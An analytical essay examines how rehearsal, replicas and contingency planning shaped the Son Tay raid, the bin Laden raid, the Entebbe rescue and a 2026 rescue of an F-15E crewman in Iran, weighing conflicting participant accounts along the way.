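According to a timeline from Special Forces Association Chapter 78, Captain Richard Meadows, who led the men inside the walls, radioed "negative items" at 2:28. "Item" was code for a prisoner. Two minutes later Sydnor ordered his men to pull back "by the normal plan". The force had switched to an alternate plan and back in about ten minutes without getting the groups confused.

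### Practising for a missing helicopter

Several accounts agree that the raiders had practised the switch. Weapons and Warfare, which draws on the task group's official report, describes rehearsals of the alternate plans during the month's delay. In *Rescue Attempt*, the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force says the raiders had practised many times what to do if part of the force failed to reach the camp, and that they recovered quickly by exchanging roles. It is harder to establish how many of the 170 practices used Plan Green.

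Plan Green worked even though the planners do not seem to have had a landing at the wrong compound in mind. They planned for a missing helicopter, and the men who did arrive would have the same work to do whether it had been shot down, had lost an engine or had landed at a school that its pilot mistook for the prison. This is one way around Clausewitz's problem that nobody can list every accident in advance. When a force arrives in only a handful of helicopters, there are far fewer combinations that could be missing than accidents that could happen, and the force can rehearse the important combinations.

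The method works only if somebody notices that a group is missing, everyone hears about it, and the remaining men can do the extra work. At Son Tay the pilot noticed at once and the radios worked. Plan Green would have been much less useful if two of the troop-carrying helicopters had gone astray.

### People who had not rehearsed

Most of the people in the operation had never practised it. Even the full-length flight in the training plan called for only nine aircraft, while 116 took part on the night of the raid. Gargus, the raid's lead navigator, writes in *Air Operations for the Son Tay Raid* (2016) that the planners never expected their small operation to become the largest night operation of the war up to then. He complains that historians focus on the small force's training and overlook the air support.

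By a strict definition, the Son Tay raiders did not have a full dress rehearsal. They rehearsed the parts that depended on one another from minute to minute, such as the guide aircraft, helicopters, Skyraiders and soldiers. The Navy pilots near Haiphong only had to drop flares at the right time, and their commanders did not tell them why. A mistake by one of these pilots would not have kept a helicopter from finding the prison.

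The tankers, whose fuel the helicopters needed to complete the trip, were an exception. Their crews were stationed in Southeast Asia and learned about the raid only around the end of October. One of them, Major Kornitzer, said at the debriefing that they had "started from scratch" and had never seen the route. They had to work out procedures that nobody had discussed with them in Florida. They flew with the rear ramp open to give a guide aircraft some light, which made refuelling rougher for the helicopter pilots. The crews had arrived a day early, and the officer leading the debriefing thought they would have been in trouble otherwise.

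Other problems involved details that no practice had covered. The crews of the guide aircraft had no individual maps for escaping on foot, because the envelopes meant to hold maps and identification cloths held only the cloths. One helicopter pilot recalled a scramble over code words and new radios about two hours before the mission. A compass failed on one guide aircraft, and an engine on the other would not start. John Waresh, a Skyraider pilot, recalls in *The Son Tay Raid Rescue Mission* that his guide aircraft was missing when he reached the rendezvous, and that the backup plan was for the Skyraiders to find their own way.

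None of these problems stopped the raid. Some were harmless by luck, since nobody in the guide aircraft needed a map. The crews could manage others because they had spare time or a spare instrument. For instance, the failed compass started working again, and the crew could have flown with the other one.

### Keeping the rehearsals secret

A Soviet satellite passed over Eglin twice a day, but the raiders probably left the cloth walls of their full-scale prison camp mock-up standing. The 1995 magazine account says they rolled up the walls and covered the post holes whenever the satellite was due. The magazine's later account calls this a myth, citing Gargus, who said American reconnaissance photographs had shown that the cloth didn't look like solid walls and that the site resembled "a stockyard in repair". His version is more credible because he took part in the training and explains why the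 raiders could leave the walls up. The mock-up had the dimensions the soldiers needed, but that didn't make it recognisable to a photo interpreter.

The planners also ordered monitoring of the practice flights for repeated routes that might reveal the target area. Communications specialists who had been told neither the real mission nor its cover story were to listen to the task group's telephones and radios and try to work out what it was preparing, which would test secrecy without relying on the planners' own judgment. The planners expected the ordinary ranger, rescue and Special Forces training around Eglin to make their exercises look unremarkable.

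Secrecy made the preparations worse in other ways. The officers who arranged support in Southeast Asia did it all in person to avoid messages and telephone calls, and one of them went to 22 locations. The American commander at Takhli, the Thai base where the force assembled, told them he could have done a better job with more notice. On the night of the raid, radar controllers who knew nothing about it kept calling one of the guide aircraft, and its crew lied to them about the aircraft's altitude.

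The raiders almost lost their helicopters too. In early November the CIA's station chief in Saigon insisted on using them for a raid in Laos, and nobody could tell him why he couldn't have them. The Air Force grounded every helicopter of that type, supposedly for safety reasons, and then made an exception for Son Tay.

The Son Tay planners settled the conflict between rehearsal and secrecy by telling most people very little and having a small core practise a great deal. They accepted the resulting trouble with tankers, maps and air traffic control. This was probably the right choice, because the raid could survive most of that trouble but might not have survived a warning to the camp.

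### Why the camp was empty

Barnett (2015), in *The Son Tay raid need for special operations forces*, writes that the prisoners left Son Tay in mid-July, just as the Joint Chiefs approved the concept of the raid. The prisoners had already gone when the soldiers began training in August. Some writers have attributed the move to a flood, supposedly caused by American cloud seeding. Colonel Richard Dutton, one of the prisoners, said the North Vietnamese had finished new quarters they had long been planning, and he called the timing a coincidence.

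The August training plan nevertheless states that intelligence sources "have confirmed the presence of US personnel at Son Tay". A more cautious briefing paper in the Department of Defense files describes the prisoners as "apparently housed" in four buildings.

The Americans had no agents in North Vietnam who could check whether the prisoners were still at Son Tay, so they relied heavily on photographs. Analysts saw weeds growing where prisoners would normally have walked, and pictures taken on 3 October showed no sign of anyone. Flights on 2 and 6 November found more activity, but photographs of activity may not show who is using a place. Shortly before the raid, a usually reliable source in Hanoi reported that the prisoners had moved. On the morning of 20 November, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency brought the chairman of the Joint Chiefs two equally large stacks of evidence,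 one suggesting that the prisoners had left and the other that they were still there.

The planners knew far more about the defences. Weapons and Warfare quotes Manor as recalling that the Americans could tell almost immediately what the North Vietnamese were seeing on radar. The planners therefore had excellent information about how to reach the camp, but what they knew was a poor basis for deciding whether to go.

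Rehearsal could not have corrected this, because practising in the mock-up another 170 times would have taught the soldiers nothing about the real cells. On 8 October, two days after the live-fire rehearsal, Manor, Blackburn and Simons told Kissinger that the mission had a "ninety-five to ninety-seven percent assurance of success". That may have been a fair estimate of the chance that the soldiers would carry out the raid as planned, but it was much too high for the chance of bringing prisoners home, unless the prisoners were almost certain to be there.

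Suppose the raiders had a 95 per cent chance of carrying out the plan and, given the two stacks of evidence, there was a 50 per cent chance that the camp held prisoners. The chance of a rescue was then 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 per cent. Perfect execution would have raised it to only 50 per cent, while proof that the prisoners were there would have raised it to 95 per cent. Proof that they had left would have let commanders cancel the raid.

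Amidon attributes the decision to launch to groupthink, and Gargus agrees that the desire for unanimity in Washington overrode a realistic appraisal. They explain persuasively how officials read the evidence, but that doesn't settle whether officials should have launched the raid. Prisoners were dying in North Vietnamese camps, and the leaders expected the raiders to get in and out safely, so an official could have thought the camp was quite likely empty and still approved the raid. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, knew that the camp might be empty, and President Nixon agreed that the raid was worth the risk. Months of successful practice may also have made the raid harder to call off, though this is a guess.

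Rehearsal takes time, and the target can change while the force is practising. At Son Tay the prisoners left before the task group existed, so rehearsal was not why the raid failed to free them. A force that had skipped rehearsal and flown as soon as the Joint Chiefs approved would have had a few days at most to reach them. The later delay could have helped, because it gave the analysts four months to notice that the prisoners had gone. To benefit from that time, they needed a clear look at the camp close to the launch. Reconnaissance aircraft tried to photograph it on 18 November and failed. A typhoon was approaching, so Manor moved the raid forward by a day, to what he later described as the only possible night for many days on either side.

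## When the replica differs from the target: the bin Laden raid

The Son Tay raiders practised on a copy with the right dimensions but were wrong about who was in the camp. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, American planners knew that solid walls surrounded the house, but their troops practised on a copy with chain-link fencing in place of the outer walls. One of the two assault helicopters crashed inside the real walls about 30 seconds into the assault, but the raid still succeeded.

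### From "I don't know" to yes

William McRaven, by then a vice admiral in charge of the command that runs the most sensitive American raids, first saw pictures of the compound in early 2011. He told CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal, that he saw nothing tactically challenging about it. He went back to his own thesis and looked for the simplest plan. He considered parachuting in or sending a truck from the American embassy but rejected both as too complicated. Instead he proposed to fly the force from Afghanistan in a couple of helicopters, land on the compound, and bring bin Laden back or kill him there.

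The journey worried him more than the house, because the helicopters had to cross 162 miles of Pakistan without alerting its air defences. The planners had chosen Black Hawks modified to be hard to detect, but these could lift less than ordinary ones, which limited the number of men.

When President Obama asked McRaven whether he could do the mission, McRaven answered, "I don't know." He said he could not judge until the SEALs had rehearsed it, and asked for three weeks. His men had raided compounds thousands of times, but never this far inside a country whose forces might shoot at them, and never in these helicopters on a mission of this kind.

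Secrecy influenced his choice of troops. An equally good Army unit had just gone to Afghanistan, and recalling it would have attracted attention. The SEALs it had replaced were on leave, so nobody would notice their absence. The SEALs arrived annoyed, expecting a pointless exercise, and learned the real target from a CIA briefer.

*Getting Bin Laden* (Schmidle, 2011) reports that the SEALs spent five days at a replica in North Carolina and then about a week at a desert site in Nevada, at about the same elevation as Abbottabad. Each night in Nevada, the aircrews flew a route modelled on the real one and hovered over a stand-in for the house while the SEALs slid down ropes. Fair (2011) criticised the article for not telling readers that Schmidle had not interviewed the SEALs. McRaven's account in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid* broadly agrees with the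 article, though he remembers only about two days at the first site.

The preparation ended with a full dress rehearsal, which the Son Tay raiders never quite had. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, watched with other senior officers and officials. The Christian Science Monitor's *'No Easy Day'* reports that Matt Bissonnette, one of the SEALs, also describes in his memoir a "rock drill" for the visitors, in which the men went through everything from the flight paths onwards. After the dress rehearsal went well, McRaven told the president they could do it.

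### How a helicopter sinks into its own downwash

The plan required both helicopters to hover close to the house. Twelve SEALs would rope down from the first into the yard. The second would drop a translator, a dog and four SEALs outside to guard the perimeter, then move over the house and put the other seven on the roof.

A helicopter stays up by pushing air down, in a stream called downwash. If it descends steeply with little forward speed, it can sink into its own downwash. Air then curls up around the tips of the blades and comes back into the rotor from above. Because this air is already moving down, the blades get less lift from pushing on it, and the helicopter sinks faster. Pilots call this vortex ring state, or settling with power. Adding power can make it worse by driving the circulating air harder.

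Solid walls can help start the same circulation. Over open ground the downwash spreads outwards, and a chain-link fence lets most of it through. Inside a walled yard, the air hits the wall, turns upwards and comes back down through the rotor, unnamed officials told the Press Herald. WYSO (2011) notes that a fast descent often causes settling with power, but a helicopter recycling air off a wall could experience it while descending more gently.

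Heat, altitude and weight reduce the power a pilot has in reserve. Air is thinner when it is hot or at high altitude, so the blades have less to push against. In the simplest textbook model of a hover, the power a rotor needs is proportional to W^1.5 / √ρ, where W is the helicopter's weight and ρ is the density of the air. A helicopter that is 10 per cent heavier than planned therefore needs about 15 per cent more power, or about 22 per cent more if the air is also 10 per cent thinner. The engines also produce less power in thin air. McRaven thought Abbottabad was above 4,000 feet, and he knew that the modified helicopters performed badly in heat and at altitude.

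Pilots can recover from settling with power if they have room. *On Air Vortexes* (Eclectic Mind, 2011), written by a helicopter pilot, says her training combined two methods, reducing the pitch of the blades and flying sideways into undisturbed air. Reducing pitch loses height and flying sideways needs open space, and a pilot hovering inside an 18-foot wall has neither. A former special operations pilot quoted in Terrace Standard's *Here's what went wrong and why* said that a pilot at 2,000 feet has plenty of time to recover, while one at 50 feet is going to hit the ground.

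### Why did it crash?

The government's first explanation was mechanical failure, which The Christian Science Monitor's *SEAL Team Six* attributes to an unnamed senior official. The Press Herald reported that officials briefing reporters by telephone called it a "malfunction" and then backtracked. A few days later McRaven briefed members of Congress, and one of them, Adam Smith, said he did not believe the aircraft had failed mechanically.

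Most later accounts blame the walls, usually together with the heat. This explanation rests mainly on anonymous sources, including two unnamed officials cited by the Press Herald. SOFREP, a website run by special operations veterans, reports that a SEAL gave the journalist Sean Naylor the same explanation for his book *Relentless Strike*. The SEAL said that air had passed through the fence at the North Carolina site, but the compound's solid walls deflected it back up into the blades. Peter Bergen also blames the failure to match the wall, in a passage quoted in AVweb's *Bin Laden Mission*. Time's *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden* also cites the weight of the stealth equipment, and says only that the walls "likely" contributed.

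Mullen said in an interview that he had watched the teams train in Nevada on a copy of the compound that had a fence in place of the walls. AVweb's *Bin Laden Raid* reports his account and makes its own connection between the fence and the crash.

Douglas Englen, who planned the air operation and led the flight, gives the most specific account from a named participant, and it doesn't mention the compound's walls. In Military Times' *Legendary special operations aviator reveals bin Laden mission details* (2020), he says the night was hotter than expected, the Black Hawk carried more fuel than expected, and extra men got on at the last minute. He says the crew miscalculated and lost effective lift as they came into the courtyard.

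Englen had studied the mission for months and knew these aircraft, so his account deserves weight. But he was flying a different helicopter about 30 miles away, and he describes some rivalry between his crews and the Black Hawk crews. He had also recommended sending the Black Hawks in first, which gives him a reason to blame the crew rather than the plan. Other accounts allow only a rough check on the extra men. Schmidle counts 23 SEALs both at the Nevada rehearsals and on the raid, while McRaven puts 24 on the raid. If men were added late, there were probably few of them.

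Some explanations of the crash are guesses. SOFREP suggested that the planned approach may have forced the pilot to land with the wind behind him. AVweb raised the possibility that he struck the wall with his tail because anti-radar coatings on the windshield made it hard to see through night-vision goggles. The writer Chuck Pfarrer, citing unnamed sources, disputes much more than the cause, claiming that the SEALs landed on the roof as planned and killed bin Laden within 90 seconds. McRaven, who was following the raid on a screen and by radio, remembers the report of bin Laden's death coming about 15 minutes into the raid.

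The main explanations are compatible, because weight and heat reduce the lift a helicopter has to spare, and disturbed air off a wall uses up some of what remains. The helicopter might have stayed in the air if it had been lighter, or if there had been a fence instead of walls. A combination seems most likely, although the public evidence can't show how much each cause contributed. Even if Englen is entirely right, the rehearsals still differed from the raid in a way that mattered, since the crews had presumably practised in cooler air or with a lighter load.

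### Why the crash did not end the raid

McRaven had worried that someone on the third floor would fire a rocket-propelled grenade at the hovering helicopter. When he raised this with the pilot, the pilot promised to get the aircraft into the "animal pen", an open part of the compound, unless he was dead at the controls. The pilot had therefore chosen an emergency landing site before takeoff.

When the helicopter began to fall, he put it there. The tail hit the outer wall and the tail rotor broke off. He drove the nose into the dirt, which kept the aircraft from rolling onto its side, and the SEALs climbed out without serious injury. The emergency had a different cause from the one he and McRaven had discussed, but the response still worked. As with Plan Green at Son Tay, it worked because the men had prepared for the loss of a helicopter, whatever caused it.

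The pilot of the second helicopter saw that something had gone wrong and gave up the hover over the roof. He landed just outside the compound, and his SEALs broke in from the ground (Horn and Balasevicius, 2012, *Slaying the Dragon*). The men from the first helicopter were already inside the walls, roughly where they would have roped down. The SEALs could no longer enter the house from the top and bottom at once, but breaking into a compound on foot was familiar work. McRaven says that the ground force had rehearsed for this several times and had plans B, C and D.

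The raiders needed another aircraft to get home. Englen says a Black Hawk crash was the "No. 1 planned contingency", and two large Chinook helicopters had flown into Pakistan with fuel and extra men, partly in case a Black Hawk crashed. Two more Chinooks waited on the Afghan side of the border with a reserve force. According to Schmidle, the planners increased the number of Chinooks to four late in the planning, after Obama said the raiders must be able to fight their way out.

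Englen flew one of the Chinooks to Abbottabad. He recalls getting there in less than ten minutes, just as the SEALs were about to blow up the wreck, but McRaven places the demolition at the end of the raid. Englen may be understating the wait, because McRaven planned to hold the backup helicopter at a rally point in nearby hills until the troops needed it. The Chinook then spent about a minute and a half on the ground and took off at its maximum weight.

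McRaven had also decided in advance what he would do at each stage of the flight. He would turn the helicopters back if the Pakistanis discovered them at the border, a quarter of the way in or at the halfway point. Past halfway, his decision would depend on how the Pakistanis were reacting and whether the force could still reach the house in time. From three-quarters of the way, he would continue whatever happened. If he lost a helicopter at the target, he would send the backup to the rally point.

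He did this because he didn't want to start weighing the options in the middle of a crisis. When the helicopter went down, he told Washington that he was amending the mission and that his men were ready for it. Morell, the CIA's deputy director, felt a lump in his throat and says McRaven's calm steadied him. McRaven attributes his calm to hearing on his headset that the men were all right and already knowing what order to give.

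### Thirty minutes planned, 48 spent

McRaven planned to spend 30 minutes at the compound, following the rule of thumb from his thesis, though he doesn't think he told his men why. After 20 or 25 minutes the ground commander reported a large collection of documents and other material on the second floor. McRaven let him gather it, grew nervous as the limit passed, and ordered everyone out at 45 minutes. By his account they left after 48 minutes, but Military Times reports 38 and Napier's *OPERATION Neptune Spear* gives about 40.

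McRaven attributed the delay to the documents, not the crash. He accepted more risk to collect intelligence that the Americans might never have another chance to get. About 40 minutes in, the Pakistanis were starting to organise a response on the ground and considering launching fighters, so his rule had been a fair estimate of how long surprised defenders would take to react. His earlier decisions did not cover a discovery like this one, so he had to decide on the night.

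### What the builders of a replica leave out

Whether a replica is accurate enough depends on what it is used for. Schmidle says that walls and chain-link fencing marked the layout of the compound. That was enough for the SEALs, who needed to learn where they would land, how far they had to run and which way to turn, since a fence stops a man about as well as a wall does. The fencing was less useful to a pilot, who needs to know how air will move beneath a hovering helicopter, because air passes through chain-link but not through a solid wall.

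Analysts had told Morell in August 2010 that the walls were 12 to 18 feet high. The planners knew this but didn't reproduce them in the replica, apparently because nobody responsible for building it thought the walls would affect the flying. Napier says workers built both practice sites hastily, which may be part of the reason.

People who build a replica focus on the features they think matter. If they misjudge this, each successful rehearsal still makes everyone more confident, including about the part of the replica that is wrong.

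Suppose a crew hovers over the fence 30 times without a crash. If the runs are independent and the risk stays the same, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a crash on each run is below about 10 per cent. After 300 safe runs, that upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. Both figures apply only to hovering over a fence. The extra 270 runs would provide hardly any evidence about hovering over a solid wall, although the crew would probably feel much safer.

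The rehearsals were still useful. They showed that the force could find the site in the dark, rope down and search the house in sequence, and they gave the translator, who had never slid down a rope from a helicopter, a chance to learn. McRaven had good grounds for changing his answer to the president, though he had weaker evidence for his confidence in the hover than for his confidence in the men on the ground.

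### A cheap test

The planners could have tested the effect of solid walls without building another compound. A crew could have hovered a fully loaded modified Black Hawk over the fence, measured the power needed to hold its height, and repeated the hover after workers fixed solid panels to the fence. If the second hover had needed noticeably more power, the pilots would have learned that solid walls made hovering harder. They could have started well above the ground and gone lower only if the readings allowed it. A steady hover wouldn't reproduce every effect of a fast descent, but it would probably have been enough to make the planners ask whether the compound's walls were a risk.

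A calculation would have been an even easier way to guard against the causes that Englen describes. Just before take-off, somebody outside the crew could have added up the weight of the fuel and passengers and used the latest temperature to work out how much lift remained. If there was too little, they could have removed some fuel or left a man behind.

These tests are harder to choose beforehand than in hindsight. The replica must have differed from the compound in hundreds of ways, most of them harmless, and the planners needed a way to recognize that the wall mattered. They could have asked each specialist to walk around the replica with photographs of the target and list every difference that affected his own job. A pilot, for example, is more likely than a carpenter to ask how a wall affects airflow.

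There were doubts about the aircraft before the raid. According to SOFREP, Naylor's sources said that the stealth Black Hawks were unstable in a hover, and that pilots had found in training that Chinooks could avoid Pakistani radar by flying behind hills. They also said that two days before the mission, the aviation regiment's commander asked McRaven to drop the stealth aircraft, and that McRaven humiliated him. McRaven denies this, and SOFREP warns that some of these SEALs had old grudges against him. Englen, who is on the record, now thinks two Chinooks could have done the whole job and probably would not have crashed.

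The planners also had little time for more tests. They wanted a moonless night, and they expected the heat after mid-May to keep the modified helicopters out of Abbottabad for about four months. The secret might not have lasted that long, because a growing number of people knew it. McRaven did delay the raid by a day because of fog and a slightly cooler forecast for Sunday. Heat is one of the things that reduce a helicopter's lift, and his attention to it makes it more plausible that he would have acted on a warning about the walls if somebody had given him one.

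### What nobody knew at launch

The largest uncertainty was whether bin Laden was in the house. Nobody had seen him there and recognised him. Late in April, Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, told the president that his reviewers put the chance at 40 to 60 per cent. CIA officials had given estimates from 40 to about 95 per cent. McRaven privately thought the chance was at least 60 per cent, but when he heard the 40 per cent figure he assumed the president would call off the raid.

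He didn't change the assault plan. The raiders would fly the same route, surround the same house and search the same rooms whether or not bin Laden was inside, and they would find out only by searching. If he was absent, they would go home. A better estimate of whether he was there could have changed the president's decision to launch the raid, but it would not have changed how the SEALs carried it out.

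Other unknowns could have changed what the men did. Al-Qaeda fighters in Iraq had sometimes wired whole buildings with explosives or slept in suicide vests. McRaven asked the CIA whether this house was rigged, and the analysts thought it wasn't, partly because women and children moved around it freely. Nobody could find out whether anyone inside would be wearing a vest. The planners thought a tunnel unlikely, since standing water nearby suggested wet ground, according to Schmidle, but McRaven assumed that bin Laden had some way out. They also could not know how Pakistani forces would react, and Obama's instruction on that question led the planners to add helicopters and troops.

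Obama was making much the same bet as Nixon had made on Son Tay. According to Napier, he later told the raiders that he had seen a fifty-fifty chance that bin Laden was there, but had been completely confident in them. The bet succeeded in 2011 because bin Laden was at home.

Morell says that Obama made the raid a covert CIA operation so that the government could deny it had happened if bin Laden wasn't there and the force got out unnoticed. The helicopter crash would probably have made that denial impossible. It woke the neighbourhood, and the SEALs' explosives left the helicopter's unusual tail intact, so television crews were able to film it the next morning.

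## Success with little specific rehearsal: Entebbe and the 2026 rescue in Iran

The SEALs who went to Abbottabad had already raided thousands of compounds, and they spent weeks rehearsing for this one, so their success doesn't show how much experience or rehearsal they needed. Two rescues with far less time for rehearsal are more informative. In 1976 Israeli commandos had about four days to plan an attack on Entebbe airport in Uganda, and one night to rehearse the whole plan. In 2026 American forces had less than two days to plan the recovery of an airman from a mountain in Iran, so any rehearsal for that rescue must have been short.

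### From the hijacking to take-off

On 27 June 1976, Palestinian and German hijackers seized an Air France flight from Tel Aviv to Paris after it stopped in Athens. They made the pilot fly to Libya and then to Entebbe, where they held the passengers in the airport's old terminal, about 1.5 kilometres from the one in use. As Drukman, Kidon and Shnerb report in *Operation Thunderbolt*, the hijackers demanded the release of 53 prisoners by 2 p.m. on 1 July.

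Major Muki Betser, the duty commander of the Israeli army's elite commando unit, Sayeret Matkal, heard the news at one o'clock that Sunday afternoon. He describes the week in Ynetnews' *Special*. The unit first prepared to storm the aircraft in case it landed in Israel, an assault it had practised in an exercise a month before. It had also attempted a real hostage rescue two years earlier, in the town of Ma'alot, where 22 students died.

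Almost two days passed before Ehud Barak, then an intelligence colonel, called Betser in to help plan a rescue at Entebbe. Betser had spent four months in Uganda training its soldiers. An Israeli company had built the airport, and the blueprints were in Israel. The eight planners considered sending soldiers disguised as freed prisoners, parachuting boats into Lake Victoria, and crossing the lake in a rented yacht. They eventually chose the plan that had at first seemed least practical. Four transport aircraft would land at the airport, and the first soldiers out would drive to the terminal in a Mercedes and two Land Rovers, posing as a senior Ugandan official and his escort.

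The hijackers made this plan workable when they separated the Israeli and Jewish passengers from the others and let 148 people go. They kept 106 people at Entebbe, 94 passengers and the 12 crew. Iddo Netanyahu, whose brother Yoni commanded Sayeret Matkal, told Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that an Israeli officer interviewed some of the freed passengers in Paris less than two days before take-off. One of them, a French officer, had an excellent memory. The Israelis showed him the blueprints, and he told them where the hostages were and how many hijackers were guarding them. He also said that the hijackers were relaxed, because Israel was negotiating and they didn't expect an attack.

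The planners' aerial photographs were five years old, so an agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, rented a light aircraft in Nairobi and took new ones as he flew over the airport pretending to have a technical fault. Betser says the agent told the control tower he could not land, while Iddo Netanyahu says he did land. The new photographs reached the commandos on Saturday, hours before they left, and showed no large cordon of Ugandan troops around the terminal. A convoy of three vehicles would have been a poor way to approach such a cordon.

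### One night on a model

Yoni Netanyahu spent most of the week commanding another exercise in Sinai, with Betser keeping him informed, then took over the final preparations. On Friday night the whole force rehearsed on a model while Motta Gur, the chief of staff, watched. According to *Yoni's Last Days*, an excerpt from the afterword to Netanyahu's published letters, two soldiers played Ugandan guards and ordered the convoy to stop. Netanyahu "shot" them with a silenced weapon, and the vehicles drove on to the terminal, where the men jumped out and ran to the entrances.

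The exercise could not show how many Ugandan soldiers would be near the building or how they would behave, because the Israelis playing them had to guess. To deal with some of the remaining uncertainty, the officers spent an hour on Saturday morning asking Netanyahu what to do if, for example, a squad was out of action and somebody had to replace it. He answered each question on the spot.

The flight to the southern tip of Sinai, where the aircraft stopped before the long journey to Uganda, was so rough that one of the assault soldiers fell ill. Netanyahu replaced him with Amos, a soldier from another part of the force. On the way to Uganda, Netanyahu sketched the terminal for Amos on the back of an air-sickness bag and explained which entrance each squad would use. Amos already knew how to enter a room and shoot accurately, so he only had to learn where to go.

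The pilots expected that the Ugandans might have switched off the runway lights, so they worked out a way of landing by radar, but they had never used it at a darkened airfield. Gur asked for proof that it worked. Joshua Shani, the lead pilot, flew him to an airport in Sinai and landed there in the dark. According to Iddo Netanyahu, Shani had secretly practised on the same runway in daylight, which made the demonstration weaker evidence that he could land this way in Uganda. Entebbe's runway was fully lit when the force arrived, so the pilots never had to rely on the new method.

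Netanyahu told the defence minister, Shimon Peres, that they had a very good chance of succeeding with almost no losses, but Shani privately thought the first men into the building had a fifty-fifty chance of surviving. The aircraft took off while the cabinet was still debating, and the approval reached them in the air.

### Two sentries

The first aircraft landed late on 3 July, seven minutes ahead of the others. The Mercedes and the Land Rovers drove off its ramp carrying 32 to 34 men, depending on the account, and went towards the old terminal with their headlights on.

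Two Ugandan sentries stood by the road. Betser told Drukman and colleagues that one sentry raised his weapon and shouted "advance". He had seen Ugandan soldiers do this every day when he worked with them, and took it for a routine challenge. He says he told Netanyahu to leave the man alone. Netanyahu hesitated, and then the men in the car fired with a silencer. The sentry fell but tried to get up, and other commandos shot him with unsilenced weapons. The noise ended the deception while the force was still outside the terminal.

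Iddo Netanyahu, who interviewed many of the participants ten years later, describes the encounter differently. He says the two guards stood exactly where his brother had placed the pretend guards in the rehearsal, and that they ordered the convoy to stop. In his account, the commandos drove within a few feet of the guards before firing the silenced weapons, and then had to finish with unsilenced gunfire. The family's side also cites Amnon Halivni, a pilot who knew Uganda. When Iddo's brother asked him on Saturday how the sentries would react, Halivni said they would shout, point their rifles and shoot if the car didn't stop.

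Both sides agree that a sentry challenged the car, that the silenced shots failed to kill him, and that loud gunfire followed. They disagree about what the sentry would have done if the car had driven past. Betser and Halivni both knew Ugandan soldiers, and nobody can check which of them was right.

Betser has also argued, with another veteran of the raid, that Netanyahu made the mistake because he had missed most of the planning. This argument is weaker, because *Yoni's Last Days* quotes Betser, under his first name, as saying that the plan for meeting two guards was to kill them with silencers, and that the force had practised this. Netanyahu therefore seems to have done what he had rehearsed, though that doesn't make it the right choice. The pretend guards had presumably stayed down when he "shot" them, so the exercise had left out the failure that gave the force away. Practising one response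 can also make a commander quicker to use it when waiting might be safer.

The IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *Operation Entebbe / Jonathan* presents the operation log and the army's official debriefing, which the General Staff's history department prepared. Iddo Netanyahu complains that the army interviewed only one officer of the unit and that a false account took hold as a result. If he is right, the debriefing would not be a neutral source. His complaint suggests that the official version is closer to Betser's than to the family's, but a document based on one officer's memory would add little independent support for Betser's account. In 2016, 35 men from the unit published their own testimonies, which Hudson Institute's interviewer understood as a response to misleading reports about the raid and its commander.

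### Into the terminal

After the gunfire, the commandos had to reach the hostages before the hijackers understood what was happening. McRaven's principle of speed is meant for such moments, but the assault started badly. Five squads were supposed to go through all the entrances at once. Betser, who commanded them, says that the vehicles stopped a little short of the planned spot and that the men got tangled up as they ran. Iddo Netanyahu says that the officer leading the charge took cover at the corner of the building and fired forwards, so that nobody could pass him, until Yoni ran ahead and shouted for the men to follow. Betser does not mention a halt.

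A bullet hit Yoni Netanyahu in the chest at about this time. The men kept going without him. He had told them before they left that things would go wrong, and that when they did, the men should get to the hostages as fast as they could and kill the hijackers. They forced their way into the main hall and used a loudspeaker to tell the hostages in Hebrew and English to stay down. The first men in killed three hijackers. A fourth stood up among the hostages with a gun, and Betser and a soldier called Amos, apparently the replacement from the flight, shot him before he could fire.

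Three hostages died in the rescue. The hijackers' fire killed Ida Borochovitch, Pasco Cohen died in the shootout, and Israeli soldiers killed Jean-Jacques Maimoni by mistake. Yoni Netanyahu died of his wound, and another soldier, Sorin Hershko, was left paralysed. The Ugandans later murdered a fourth hostage, Dora Bloch, who had gone to hospital before the raid. Some early headlines announced that all 106 people had been rescued, but if that figure includes Bloch, 102 survived. The Israelis also killed Ugandan soldiers, but Drukman and colleagues don't say how many.

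The force spent 51 minutes in Uganda, well over McRaven's half hour. Most of the danger to the hostages probably came between the first loud shot and the fight in the hall. In that short time, a practised assault team did a familiar job in a building it had never entered. The squads' confusion outside suggests that a few more nights of rehearsal on the model would have helped. But the released passengers had supplied the hostages' location, which the force could not have learned from more practice.

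### An airman on a mountain

The Americans in 2026 had even less time. A shoulder-fired missile brought down an F-15E fighter over south-western Iran at 4:40 a.m. on Friday 3 April, according to Military Times' *The rescue mission that brought 2 F-15E Strike Eagle crew members home* (2026). The two men on board ejected and landed miles apart. About six hours later, a rescue force reached the pilot in daylight, under heavy fire.

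The weapons systems officer, a colonel whom the Air Force identifies only as "Bravo", was much harder to find. *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops inside Iran* (Slayton, 2026) reports his account from September. His parachute partly failed, and he hit the ground at more than 70 miles an hour and broke his back. (An unnamed source had told reporters in April that he had sprained an ankle.) He still climbed a ridge about 7,000 feet high and hid in a crevice.

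American officials located a signal from his beacon about 14 hours after the crash, according to *'We got him'*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. To make sure that an Iranian wasn't using the beacon to set a trap, they asked him a question about his father that only he could answer. The CIA confirmed on the morning of 4 April that he was alive and hidden, and the rescuers waited until dark. They had roughly a day to plan around a known location, and less than that after the CIA's confirmation.

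*Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) collects details of the plan from the White House briefing and CBS News. The planners prepared at least four options, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, chose one in which two MC-130J transport aircraft would land at night about ten miles from the officer. Crews would unload small helicopters, assemble them in about 15 minutes and fly them seven minutes to the ridge. American intelligence indicated that the Iranians expected helicopters to fly the whole way, which low cloud would have made harder anyway.

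Accounts of the landing site differ. The New York Times reported that special operations forces had developed the airstrip earlier for possible rescues or other emergencies. CBS reported that planners studied two landing zones during the crisis and picked the closer one, on farmland, and President Trump insisted that it was a farm and "not a runway". These can all be true if somebody had already prepared the farmland as a possible airstrip and the planners then chose it. In that case, people did part of the specific preparation before the aircraft crashed, knowing that someone might need rescuing in the area but not who or when.

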